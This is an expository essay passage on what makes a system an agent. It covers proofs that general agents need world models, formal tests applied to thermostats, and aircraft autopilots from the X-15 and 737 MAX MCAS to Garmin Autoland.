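Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the proof to agents that choose partly at random and cannot see everything. For random agents, the proof requires a failure rate below one half, because otherwise they could answer every either-or question by tossing a coin and reveal nothing. Even if every state looks the same to the agent, it must know the probabilities, because the goals refer to the real states. It may therefore achieve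 a goal without being able to tell. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it could be perfect without knowing the underlying world. The need for a model thus depends partly on how people state the goals.

### What an agent must remember

In all these proofs the environment follows the same rules throughout. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, consider an agent that may be in any of several environments and isn't told which. They prove that if two environments require different actions in the same situation, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must have different memories in each when it reaches that situation. If one action is good enough in both, its memories can be the same. A thermostat can serve a draughty flat and a well-insulated one without remembering which it is in, because heating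 is the right response to cold in both.

Yamin and colleagues' experiment resembles Ashby's autopilot with the reversed ailerons. An agent walks down a corridor to a fork and has to reach either the upper or the lower end. In half of the episodes, the controls for up and down are swapped. An agent without memory that picked a direction would succeed half the time, but the one they trained succeeded in only 19 per cent of episodes, because it often dithered at the fork until time ran out. Agents with some memory of the episode succeeded in 75 to 88 per cent. Each design had only eight training runs, so the differences among the agents with memory mean little, but the gap between them and the agent without memory is large.

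The researchers then tried to tell from each agent's internal state whether the controls were swapped. When an agent first reached the fork, they could do no better than chance, because nothing had yet happened to reveal it. After the agent had tried one direction and come back, they were right at least 97 per cent of the time for agents with memory, but still did no better than chance for the agent without it.

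An agent can remember which environment it is in without having a model of the world. Ashby's homeostat did something similar, because its switch settled at a different setting after he reversed a connection, but it could not have predicted what any setting would do. Yamin and colleagues prove that if an agent's memory also contains enough to judge how well each action would serve a varied set of test goals, someone could recover from it roughly what each action would do next. In the experiment, a program guessing one agent's next position at the fork was wrong 46 per cent of the time without the agent's memory and 17 per cent of the time with it.

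### Range, length and feedback

These results suggest that agents need world models because of the combined variety and length of their goals. Variety alone isn't enough. A thermostat with twenty settings can pursue twenty goals, but each requires the same simple comparison between the room's temperature and the setting. Someone who turned the dial and watched the boiler would learn only whether the room was colder than the setting, and nothing about how fast the boiler heats it. Length alone isn't enough either. A washing machine completes a long series of steps in the right order, but an engineer fixed that order in advance, and nobody can ask the machine to choose between two plans.

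Feedback does not create the need for a model. The robot's first step in the building reveals what information it has about the door, because it takes that step before pushing the door, when there is no error signal to guide it. A thermostat can correct a poor choice once the room gets too cold, but a robot that steps the wrong way has already committed itself to the less likely alternative. The integral term seems to be an exception, since it is a model inside a feedback controller with a single goal. But it too is useful when the error is zero and feedback provides no guidance.

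Richens and Everitt (2024) separately prove, in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, that an agent which can adapt to a wide enough range of changes in its environment must have learned what causes what there. Their proof covers tasks such as diagnosis from fixed evidence, where there is no feedback loop because the agent's decision does not affect the environment. The result also shows that changes in the environment can create the need for a model even when the agent has only one goal.

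The common claim is therefore roughly right about what each kind of system needs. A system needs a world model to carry out many long and varied instructions, but a controller with one simple goal can work without one if it can correct its mistakes as it goes. The claim fails as a definition of an agent, because a weather-forecasting program has a far better model of the world than any can-collecting robot but does not act on it.

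## Tests that separate agents from devices, 2009–2026

Having a world model does not make something an agent, so researchers have looked for other tests. Since 2009 they have proposed examining where a system's goals come from, which description best predicts its behaviour, what it would do if its actions had different effects, and whether its rules change. Most of them discuss the thermostat, but they disagree about whether it is an agent.

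### Norms from inside the system

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, took their test from the study of living things. They complained that earlier definitions, including Russell and Norvig's, relied on words like "perceiving" and "acting" that are as hard to define as "agent". They proposed three conditions instead:

- Individuality: the system marks itself off from its surroundings, without needing an observer to do so.
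- Interactional asymmetry: the system actively changes how it and its surroundings interact.
- Normativity: the interaction can succeed or fail by a standard that comes from the system itself.

A bacterium swimming towards food meets all three conditions. It makes and repairs its own membrane, it drives its own movement, and it will die if it finds nothing to eat. In Parkinson's disease, the body produces a tremor, but the tremor fails on normativity because it serves none of the body's norms. A kitten warmed by its mother gets something it needs, but the mother is the one acting.

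Asymmetry was the hardest condition to define. The 1943 classification had separated active from passive behaviour by the source of energy, which made a soaring bird passive. Barandiaran and his co-authors thought that a gliding bird does act, because it steers with small movements while the wind supplies the power. Statistical measures of influence do not help much either, since diving off a cliff and falling off it are almost the same physical event after the first split second. They proposed that a system and its surroundings always affect each other, but an agent sometimes changes the conditions under which they do so. A diver, for example, does this by pushing off from solid ground into free fall.

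In the full definition, an agent is a network of processes that keep one another going and that would run down if separated. The network adjusts its interactions with its surroundings in ways that help maintain some of those processes.

A thermostat fails this test. Its parts do not maintain one another, since its metal strip would last just as long on a workbench. Its owner chose the 20-degree setting, and the thermostat is not harmed if the room freezes. Barandiaran and colleagues write that systems which satisfy only norms "imposed from outside" should not serve as models of agency, which also excludes the Gyro-pilot. Grey Walter's tortoise comes closer, because it had to drive into its hutch to recharge or it would stop running, but it could not make or repair its own circuits.

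The definition does not require life, and the processes could also be habits or patterns of brain activity. In *I Act Therefore I Live?*, Tomczyk notes that the three conditions never mention being alive and argues that this approach can establish agency in systems that combine people with machines.

These conditions turn Hans Jonas's complaint about the torpedo into something a biologist could check. The main objection is that they address where a system's goals come from but not how well it pursues them. A machine that could plan better than any person would not be an agent if a company had given it its goal, and whether it counts as an agent might not matter to someone trying to predict or stop it. Barandiaran and colleagues also admit that whether a change alters the conditions of an interaction or is just part of the interaction "is often a matter of choice for the modeler".

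### Two descriptions of the same behaviour

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, set aside the origin of goals and turned Dennett's physical and intentional stances into a calculation. A *device* description states directly what output follows each input. An *agent* description states a goal, and the observer works out which outputs would achieve it. The observer starts by giving the two kinds of description equal odds, watches the system, and applies Bayes' rule:

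P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

M_g is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all the agents the observer considers, and M_d is the same average over devices. Orseau and his co-authors call these averages mixtures.

In principle the device mixture could include every possible computer program, with shorter programs given more weight. But one of those programs is an interpreter that takes any goal and computes the behaviour that achieves it. Every agent is then also a device, with a description that is longer only by the fixed length of the interpreter. The paper suggests penalizing programs that take a long time to run, which would give these descriptions of agents much less weight.

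The experimenters moved a triangle across a simple grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In an agent description, the triangle wants one of the balloons and usually takes the best step towards it, but makes mistakes at an unknown rate. In a device description, its next step depends only on its last step and what is directly in front of it. With four possible last steps and six possible things in front, there are 24 contexts and about 280 trillion fixed rules.

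| What the triangle did | Better description | How many times likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Hundreds of millions |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | Device | At least tens of millions |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | About 900 |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would do | Agent | About 100,000 |
| Headed for one balloon, then turned back for another | Agent | Hundreds of trillions |
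| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 |

The slow trip to the blue balloon still looks like the work of an agent because the balloon was hard to reach, and simple reactions would explain the route even less well. The result for the change of balloon depends on the observer's assumptions. Orseau and colleagues allowed for agents that occasionally switch goals, and without that allowance the device description would have fit much better. Both descriptions fit the random steps poorly, so the preference for a device means little there.

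### Ten moves towards a balloon

As a simple example of the calculation, suppose the triangle moves right ten times across an open floor, the context never changes, and moving right is always the single best step towards the red balloon.

An observer who knows nothing about the rate of mistakes gives an agent that wants the red balloon a 1/2 chance of making the best first move. After one good move the chance of another rises to 2/3, then to 3/4, and so on. Red is only one of four goals, so the whole product counts for a quarter:

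1/4 × (1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × 10/11) = 1/44

The other goals can only add to this, so the agent mixture gives the ten moves a probability of at least 1/44. A device could make any of four moves at first, and each move to the right makes the next one more likely:

1/4 × 2/5 × 3/6 × … × 10/13 = 1/286

The probability that the triangle is an agent is therefore at least

(1/44) / (1/44 + 1/286) = 87 per cent

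Now suppose that the route to the red balloon turns off after five squares and the triangle carries straight on. Only five of its ten moves suit the goal. The likelihood for that goal becomes

1/11 × 1/252 × (1/3)⁵ ≈ 1/670,000

There are 252 ways to choose which five of the ten moves are mistakes, and each mistake could have been any of three wrong moves. The device likelihood is still 1/286, because the triangle made the same ten moves as before and only the route to the balloon has changed. Unless another goal fits better, the device description is now favored by more than 2,000 to one.

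The result also depends on the observer's list of goals. If the list had 26 equally likely goals instead of four, and only one suited the moves, the agent mixture would get almost exactly 1/286 in the first case, and the observer would be undecided.

Orseau and colleagues put the thermostat on the "knife edge" between agent and device, though they did not run the calculation on one. "If the temperature is too low, start heating" is about as simple as "keep the temperature near the setting", so neither description has a clear advantage. Their example of a much clearer agent is the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network chooses moves without searching ahead, so it only reacts to the position on the board. But a description of its mechanism would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is very short, so a purely reactive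 system can still be an agent under this test.

### What if the heater cooled the room?

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, raise two objections to this method. If a system makes only one choice between two options, as the thermostat does, its behaviour already has such a short description that naming a goal cannot shorten it. The method also considers only what a system actually does, so it cannot tell when a system serves a goal by accident, like a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe and reduce the flow.

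"Discovering Agents" (2022) proposes that agents are systems that would adapt their policy, the rule by which they choose actions, if their actions influenced the world in a different way. For example, a company would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, but a rock in a pipe would stay as it is if the pipe were wider.

In their simplest example, a mouse stands on the middle one of three squares. It can step left or right, but the floor is icy and it ends up where it meant to go only 75 per cent of the time. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time. If the mouse steps right, its chance of getting the cheese is

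0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it steps left, the chance is 0.30. An experimenter changes one rule of this small world at a time and repeats the trials until the mouse has had a chance to learn. If the cheese is now usually on the left, a sensible mouse steps left. If the ice gets so bad that the mouse slides the wrong way 75 per cent of the time, it should also step left, because it will probably end up on the right. If its choices follow changes like these, it is making a decision.

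Further experiments can identify the mouse's goal. If the experimenter hands out cheese regardless of where the mouse ends up, the mouse no longer has any reason to respond to changes in the ice, because its position was only a means to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure correctly identifies every agent, decision and goal under certain assumptions, including that agents always make the best available choice. It can fail when two agents share a goal. For example, it labels a person and a robot helping that person as a single agent.

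Kenton and colleagues apply the test to a thermostat by imagining a heater altered to cool the room. The thermostat keeps turning the heater on when the room is cold, so it does not adapt and is not an agent by itself. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known that the heater cooled the room. The thermostat together with the process that created it does adapt, so the combination counts as an agent. Dretske had similarly traced the connection between the metal strip and the boiler to what an engineer knew.

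The same distinction applies to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. During training, different consequences would have produced a different policy, so the training process is an agent. After training, the policy usually stays fixed and generally fails the test. AlphaGo's network would probably not be an agent by itself, though it was one of Orseau and colleagues' clearest cases of an agent.

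The test is too easy to pass if it includes the process that created the object. If nails were softer, toolmakers would make lighter hammers, so a hammer considered with its makers passes, just as a thermostat considered with its designers does. In both cases the people adapt, so passing the test is no reason to call the object an agent.

The process that creates a system is more informative when it is itself a machine. Tom Everitt, one of Kenton's co-authors, had earlier proposed, with other researchers, a system that recommends content based on the clicks that a model of the user predicts. They thought it would have no incentive to change real users' opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that engineers usually build such a model from data about real users. If people's opinions responded differently to recommendations, the data would change, then the model, and then what the system learned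 to recommend. By this test, the system would be influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way.

### Consistent beliefs and compared actions

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, examine a system's internal states, regardless of how the system came about. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the decision-maker cannot see everything that matters.) A system passes if an observer can assign a belief to each state so that the beliefs change as probability theory requires with each input, and every action is the best one for some goal given the current belief. The beliefs have to be consistent but need not be true, so a machine can pass while being completely wrong about its surroundings.

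A thermostat that switches at exactly 20 degrees can pass the test. The observer interprets "boiler on" as certainty that the room is cold and "boiler off" as certainty that it is warm, and assumes the goal is to heat the room only when it is cold. The beliefs then follow the sensor, and each action is the best one. However, an observer can make the test trivial by allowing a goal that values every outcome equally, because every action is then the best one and any machine can pass. Biehl and Virgo partly accept the observer's role, because they define an agent as the machine and its interpretation together.

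Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, set a much higher standard, requiring an agent to build a world model, use it to compare the likely consequences of different actions, and reliably take the best one. They argue that a purely quantum system could not do this, because comparing actions requires copying the model and quantum theory forbids copying an unknown state.

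Adlam and colleagues give the example of someone deciding whether to walk to campus or take the bus. Getting wet counts for −10, exercise counts for +5, and the chance of rain is 80 per cent. Walking is then worth 0.8 × (−10 + 5) + 0.2 × 5 = −3, so the person should take the bus if that is worth more. Adlam and colleagues allow that a thermostat may be "agent-like" in a broad and metaphorical sense, but it does not compare options. They do not claim that theirs is the only correct concept of agency. It would be a strange one for biologists, because the bacterium that met all of the 2009 conditions would presumably fail, since it can swim towards food without imagining the alternatives.

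### Reference frames

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, think that nobody can decide whether a system is an agent without first making choices that the system itself does not settle. They start from the 2009 conditions but treat having a goal and adapting to pursue it as separate, which makes four conditions. Each requires a choice, and they call the four choices together a reference frame. The thermostat and the mouse on the ice help to illustrate them:

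- **The boundary.** The system could be the unit on the wall, the unit and the boiler, or both of these and the person who turns the dial.
- **The source of action.** Kenton and colleagues' procedure gives different results depending on which variables the observer includes. If the observer leaves the cheese out of the mouse's world, the mouse's goal becomes its position.
- **The goal.** Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can be said to want 20 degrees, and a rock can be said to want to roll downhill. An observer needs some principle for dismissing goals like these, such as whether they help to predict anything.
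- **Adaptation.** A thermostat's output changes with the temperature, so it adapts if any change of output counts. Its rule stays the same, so it does not adapt if only a change of rule counts.

Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, but their argument shows only that someone has to make them. They leave open how to choose a frame and suggest predictive power as one possible principle. If that or another principle is sound, the choice is not arbitrary. They also describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal proof to later work.

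Speed depends on a reference frame, but it is not arbitrary. A passenger walking forward through a train may be moving at 5 kilometres an hour relative to the train and 105 relative to the track. Similarly, a thermostat adapts to a heater that cools only if the system includes the thermostat's designers. Two people who disagree about the thermostat may only have drawn different boundaries around the system. The comparison is imperfect because physicists have a rule for converting a speed from one frame to another, and nobody has such a rule for agency.

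*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) takes a similar position. It defines agents relative to several stated choices, including what counts as outside the system and how long a period to consider, but denies that this makes agency "an arbitrary observer effect". Its claims compare systems under the same choices.

Barandiaran and colleagues would resist the first of Abel's choices. They argued that if an agent's boundary always depended on an observer, the observer's boundary would depend on another observer, and so on without end. They concluded that some systems must set their own boundaries. A bacterium builds its own membrane, which gives everyone a good reason to draw the line there. With a thermostat, there is no equally good reason to include the boiler or leave it out. This suggests that some frames are better than others, at least for living things. Agency still seems to be relative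 to stated choices, but people can give reasons for those choices.

### Memory and changing rules

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, reject frame-dependence because it "makes agency a property of perspective rather than of the system itself". They also think behaviour alone cannot settle whether something is an agent. The best poker player at a table may lose through bad luck, so the result of a game can hide a player's skill. Two systems can also behave alike for different internal reasons, so anyone who judges by behaviour alone may mistake an imitation for an agent.

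They propose looking at how a system processes information, and distinguish three classes:

- Class I systems respond only to their present input, as in a simple reflex.
- Class II systems also have an internal state that carries traces of past inputs, but they combine the two by a fixed rule.
- Class III systems change the rule itself as a result of their own earlier outputs.

If I is the input, R the output and T the rule, then apart from random noise a Class III system follows

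R(t) = T(t)[I(t)], with T(t+1) = G(T(t), R(t))

where G determines how each output changes the rule. In a Class II system T never changes. Kagan and colleagues argue that a system must be in Class III to be an agent, but that being in Class III is not enough to make it one.

They simulated a thermostatic switch as an example of Class I, a memristor for Class II, and a memristor that slowly adjusts its own sensitivity for Class III. A memristor is an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltages it has already received. They fed each device a regular wave and plotted output against input. The switch produced two fixed lines. The ordinary memristor traced the same loop repeatedly, because the same voltage gave different currents depending on earlier voltages. The adaptive memristor's loop gradually drifted. These plots use only inputs and outputs, so they support careful experiments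 on behaviour better than they support abandoning behaviour as evidence.

Kagan and colleagues put "on/off" thermostats in Class I of this hierarchy and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, but "bang-bang" is just the engineers' name for on-off control. An ordinary thermostat belongs in Class II, because the position of its contact works as a memory. The simulated thermostat is flipped between two settings at regular intervals by an outside signal, whatever its input, which makes it more like a heater on a timer than a feedback controller. Thermostats don't qualify as agents in either class, since neither class is enough for agency.

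A thermostat that learned how long its flat takes to warm up would probably reach Class III, and so would Ashby's homeostat, because it changed its own connections.

More fundamentally, the boundary between Class II and Class III depends on how an observer describes the machine. The adaptive memristor changes two of its own settings according to fixed equations, so an observer who counts those settings as part of the device's internal state can describe it as Class II with a larger memory. Kagan and colleagues reason this way about the ordinary memristor, which stays in Class II because its state changes but the form of its law does not. Ashby had noticed the same thing about the homeostat. The hierarchy therefore still depends on a reference frame, because someone has to decide what counts as the rule and what counts as the state.

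### Verdicts on a thermostat

The table shows whether an ordinary on-off thermostat qualifies as an agent under each test. The results for Barandiaran and colleagues and for Biehl and Virgo are inferences from the conditions they set.

| Test | What an agent must do or be | Is a thermostat an agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Barandiaran and colleagues | Maintain itself and act by its own norms | No |
| Orseau and colleagues | Be easier to describe by a goal than by an input-output rule | Borderline |
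| Kenton and colleagues | Adapt its policy if its actions had different effects | Not alone, but yes with its designers |
| Biehl and Virgo | Have states that an observer can interpret as consistent beliefs, and act in the best way for a goal | Yes, if it has a single switching point and the observer chooses a suitable interpretation |
| Adlam and colleagues | Compare actions using a world model and reliably take the best | No, except as a metaphor |
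| Abel and colleagues | Meet four conditions within a chosen reference frame | It depends on the frame |
| Kagan and colleagues | Change its own rule as a result of its outputs, among other things | No |
| Dias Ferreira | Have five compulsory elements, including a judgement of how much a situation matters | No |

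## Aircraft autopilots between controller and agent, 1947–2026

In September 1947 a US Air Force C-54 transport flew from Newfoundland to England without anyone aboard touching the controls, even for take-off and landing. People had chosen the destination and prepared the sequence of settings beforehand. In December 2025 an automatic system chose an airport in Colorado and landed a much smaller aircraft there. Both systems count as autopilots, although they did very different jobs. Even a single airliner's autopilot combines several controllers that do different jobs, and only some of them work like a thermostat.

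### One descent through five layers

Suppose an airliner is cruising at 35,000 feet towards a sea-level runway that points due west. Its **flight management computer** holds the route that the crew entered, along with the aircraft's weight, the forecast winds and tables of how the aircraft performs. From these it works out where to start down. A descent at 3 degrees loses about 318 feet per nautical mile, so going from 35,000 to 3,000 feet takes

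32,000 ÷ 318 ≈ 100 nautical miles

A tailwind equal to a tenth of the airspeed increases the distance to 110 miles, so the computer starts the descent ten miles earlier. It also weighs fuel against time, using a figure from the airline called the cost index. If flying slower saves 100 kilograms of fuel but adds three minutes, and the airline values a minute as much as 30 kilograms of fuel, the delay counts as 90 kilograms and the slower speed is better. At 40 kilograms a minute, the faster speed is better.

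The **outer loops** hold quantities such as altitude and heading. Suppose the aircraft levels off at 3,000 feet and sinking air takes it down to 2,900. If the altitude loop commands 5 feet a minute of climb for every foot of error, it now commands 500 feet a minute. At 200 knots, that requires a path about 1.4 degrees upwards, so the loop raises the target pitch, the angle of the nose, by about that much. The heading loop works the same way. To turn from 300 degrees to 270, it might command one degree of bank per degree of error, up to a limit of 25. The aircraft then banks at 25 degrees until it has 25 degrees left to turn, and gradually levels its wings.

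The **inner loops** produce those angles by comparing the wanted pitch and bank with gyroscope readings and moving the elevators and ailerons many times a second. They use the kind of rate term that Minorsky had analysed for ships. An inner loop's setpoint usually comes from an outer loop, whose own setpoint may come from the flight management computer.

**Mode logic** determines which outer loops are active. As the airliner nears the runway, the crew arms the approach mode. The heading loop keeps working until the aircraft is close to the centre of a radio beam that marks the runway's direction, when the logic replaces it with a loop that follows the beam. The logic later replaces the altitude loop with one that follows a second beam down at 3 degrees. Both changes happen automatically. Pilots have to read the active modes from a display, and they sometimes misunderstand what the aircraft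 is about to do.

**Automatic landing** takes over the last part. At about 135 knots on a 3-degree path, the aircraft sinks at 12 feet a second, which is too fast for a comfortable touchdown. From 50 feet, a simple landing law could set the wanted rate of descent by height:

descent in feet per second = 2 + height in feet ÷ 5

This gives a target descent rate of 12 feet a second at 50 feet, 4 at 10 feet and 2 at the runway, which the aircraft reaches about nine seconds after the manoeuvre begins. Without the added 2, the target rate would fall to zero along with the height, and the aircraft would float above the runway. Because a mistake at this height leaves no time for recovery, some airliners run three sets of sensors and computers and disconnect any set that disagrees with the other two.

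| Layer | What sets its goal | What it models | What it can choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner loops | Outer loops, or the crew | At most the next few seconds, through a rate term | How far to move the control surfaces |
| Outer loops | The crew's dials or the flight management computer | Very little | Pitch and bank, within limits |
| Mode logic | Designers' rules and the modes the crew arms | Nothing, but it keeps a record of the current mode | Which loop is in charge |
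| Flight management computer | The crew's route and the airline's cost index | Wind, weight, fuel use and performance | Speeds and where to descend |
| Automatic landing | The crew's choice of runway and the designers' landing law | A standard touchdown | When to start raising the nose |

### Where planning begins

The inner loops are close to Russell and Norvig's simple reflex agents because they act mostly on present readings. An integral term adds some memory, and so does mode logic, which responds to the same radio signal differently depending on whether the crew has armed the approach. Neither requires the autopilot to predict what would happen if it acted differently.

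The flight management computer is a goal-based agent when it finds a descent that reaches 3,000 feet at the right place, and a utility-based one when it trades flight time against fuel use. Of the five layers, it comes closest to Adlam and colleagues' standard of using a world model to compare actions, but it compares only a small set of them. If an unexpected tailwind carries the airliner above its planned path, the computer on many airliners can display a message calling for more drag, but a pilot has to extend the wing panels that produce it.

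Orseau and colleagues' comparison of descriptions separates the inner loop from the flight management computer in a similar way. For an inner loop, the rule "move the elevator in proportion to the pitch error" is about as short as the goal "keep the nose at this angle", so the comparison does not clearly favour either description, as with the thermostat. For the flight management computer, a table of everything it would do in every wind, at every weight, would be enormous, whereas the goal "take the cheapest permitted path" is short.

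Kenton and colleagues' test of whether a system would adapt if its actions had different effects is harder for the computer to pass, because it adapts only to differences that its designers gave it a way to represent. If someone enters a new wind or weight, it produces a new plan. If damage doubles the aircraft's drag and nobody enters the change, its predictions will be wrong and it may go on using the same performance tables.

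### A controller that adjusted itself

The X-15, an American rocket plane of the 1960s, needed a controller that could cope with such changes. Its control surfaces had almost no air to push against near the top of its flights, while lower down a small movement had a large effect. A correction of fixed strength would be too weak high up or too strong lower down.

The third X-15 had a self-adjusting controller made by Honeywell. It increased the strength of its corrections, called the gain, until the aircraft's controls began a slight, rapid oscillation, then reduced the gain enough to keep the oscillation small. Jenkin had turned up his governor by hand until it oscillated, whereas Honeywell's controller used the start of oscillation to set its own gain, without a separate measurement of air density.

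On 15 November 1967 Major Michael Adams flew this aircraft to 266,000 feet and Mach 5.2. According to NASA's *X-15 Ship #3 Launched over Delamar Lake, NV*, an electrical disturbance during the climb made the aircraft harder to control. It drifted off its heading and went into a spin. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* places the loss of control at 230,000 feet and nearly Mach 5. Adams recovered from the spin through some combination of his own technique and the aircraft's natural stability, but came out upside down in a dive at Mach 4.7.

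The adaptive controller then set the aircraft oscillating in pitch. As the air thickened, the control surfaces became more powerful, so the gain needed to come down, but the oscillation kept the adjusting mechanism from lowering it. The pitching grew more violent, the aircraft broke up and Adams died. NASA's later review, *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, describes it as the only fatal accident to the crew of an aerospace vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. A caption to Edwards Air Force Base's *X-15 in flight* quotes a NASA report that attributed the accident to a "stable, albeit non-robust adaptive controller", meaning one that is stable in the conditions its designers assumed but can fail badly outside them.

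According to NASA, the controller did not cause the initial problem, so the accident is weak evidence that self-adjustment is dangerous in general. But it does show how little information a machine may need to adapt. The controller measured oscillation and followed a rule for changing one kind of setting. That rule did not distinguish an aircraft flying normally from one that had just come out of a spin upside down.

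The X-15's controller does surprisingly well on the formal tests of agency. It changed its own rule as a result of its outputs, which Kagan and colleagues require of an agent but do not consider sufficient. It also passes part of Kenton and colleagues' test, because it would have settled on different gains if its control surfaces had been stronger or weaker. But it could not have adapted if a mechanic had reversed the controls, because it could change the size of a correction but not its direction. Ashby's homeostat could recover from a reversed connection, but it was far too slow to fly an aircraft.

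### A false reading on the 737 MAX

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on Boeing's 737 MAX responded automatically to help a human pilot fly, and worked only when the autopilot was off. The MAX's engines were larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, which changed how its nose behaved at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When that angle passed a threshold, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down and make the control column feel heavier.

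According to a review of the aircraft by the FAA (2020), the US aviation regulator, MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees a second, by up to 2.5 degrees at low speed, so a full command lasted about nine seconds. The original version used one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. If a pilot countered MCAS with the trim switches on the control wheel and then released them, it reset and could issue a new command five seconds later. The designers had assumed that a pilot using the switches would fully rebalance the aircraft.

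On 28 October 2018 engineers in Bali fitted a replacement sensor, left wrongly calibrated by an earlier repair, to the left side of a Lion Air 737 MAX. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, found that the left sensor's readings then differed from the right's by about 21 degrees. On the next flight, to Jakarta, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the crew switched off the stabilizer's motor. They turned the stabilizer wheel by hand for the rest of the flight.

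The following morning a different crew took off from Jakarta in the same aircraft, as Flight 610. They retracted the flaps for the last time at about 06:25, and the recording ended less than seven minutes later. In that time the flight recorder logged at least 26 automatic nose-down commands, roughly one every 16 seconds, and at least 34 manual nose-up commands. The crew usually brought the stabilizer back above 5 units, on a scale where each unit is one degree and zero is fully nose-down. Two full automatic commands of 2.5 degrees each would move it from 5 units to zero. In the last minute the pilots' corrections became shorter than the automatic commands, the stabilizer moved almost to zero, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

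A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019. The two accidents killed 346 people, according to Aerospace Manufacturing and Design.

MCAS consisted of a threshold, a timer and a fixed table of responses, but an observer who saw only the movements of the stabilizer might have found it strikingly purposeful. It kept returning to the same end despite 34 attempts to stop it, and on Rosenblueth and Wiener's sliding scale, such persistence against disturbances counts toward purposefulness. The sensor's function was to indicate the angle of attack, so on Dretske's account it misrepresented that angle, and every command followed correctly from the error. MCAS had no second reading that could have exposed the mistake, whereas Dennett's improved thermostat could also see whether people were shivering.

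Boeing's redesigned MCAS software compares both sensors and does not activate if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. The Lion Air sensors differed by almost four times that much. The new software also allows only one activation for each high-angle event, and it stops moving the stabilizer while the pilots can still control the nose with the elevators. In Kenton and colleagues' terms, MCAS by itself did not adapt when its actions proved disastrous, but the larger system that included Boeing and its regulators did. That adaptation came after two crashes, so it matters a good deal where an observer draws the system's boundary.

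### Garmin Autoland

Garmin, an American maker of cockpit electronics, sells Autoland, an emergency system for use when the pilot of a small aircraft collapses. Anyone aboard can start it by pressing a button, and it can also start automatically. It then takes over the controls, selects an airport and runway, flies there and lands. It also communicates with air traffic controllers (Ryan, 2026, *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval*). US and European regulators approved it for the PC-12 PRO, a single-engined turboprop, in September 2026.

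On an airliner, the crew enters the destination and every lower layer of control works toward reaching it. Autoland's fixed goal is a safe landing, and it can choose the destination. Suppose the nearest airport is 10 minutes away with a short runway, and another is 25 minutes away with a long runway facing into the wind. A system that ranks airports can compare the two, unlike one that only follows a route, but its designers have to decide in advance how to weigh the extra 15 minutes against the easier landing. A passenger who knew that the pilot was having a heart attack might accept a more difficult landing to save that time.

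Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. Garmin confirmed that an activation at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver, had ended in a successful landing (Thurber, 2025). The aircraft was a twin-engined King Air built in 1984, and a workshop had installed the system in February 2025, according to King Air Magazine. In the first official account, reported in ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025), the FAA said that the pilot had lost communication with controllers and that the system "was activated".

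Autoland activated automatically when the cabin lost pressure at 23,000 feet, according to FLYING Magazine's *Garmin’s Autoland Passes First Real-World Test*. The two pilots were conscious and chose to monitor the system because the flying conditions were complicated. According to heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time*, they had put on oxygen masks, and the flight from Aspen was already bound for Rocky Mountain Metropolitan.

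The landing is therefore good evidence that Autoland can land an aircraft in a real emergency, but much weaker evidence about its choices, because it selected the same airport that the pilots had selected before take-off. One success is also weak evidence of reliability, since a system that could handle only half of such emergencies would have an even chance of succeeding in its first. Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, reported in October 2026 that this was still the only recorded activation outside tests.

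Autoland's automatic start also bears on Dias Ferreira's question of whether a system can judge when to act. Loss of cabin pressure is a sensible reason to take over, since pilots without oxygen soon become confused and then unconscious. But a rule based on cabin pressure does not check whether anyone can still fly. On this occasion the pilots made that judgement themselves and left the system engaged.

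### Learned pilots

Engineers designed the rules for all of these systems, including the X-15's rule for adjusting its gain. The newest experimental autopilots get their rules from reinforcement learning in simulation. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes one that flew a simulated F-16 in dogfights. It had several learned policies, each specialized for a different part of a fight, and another learned policy that repeatedly selected among them. An airliner's mode logic and outer loops are arranged the same way, but their rules are written by hand. The system beat a graduate of the US Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course 5–0 and came second in the tournament.

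Software pilots trained by machine learning have since flown real aircraft. The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force rebuilt to test autonomous flight software, and in 2023 it flew a mock dogfight against an F-16 with a human pilot. Considerable limits remained in May 2025, when *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) noted that the aircraft did not use real-world sensors or face uncooperative opponents.

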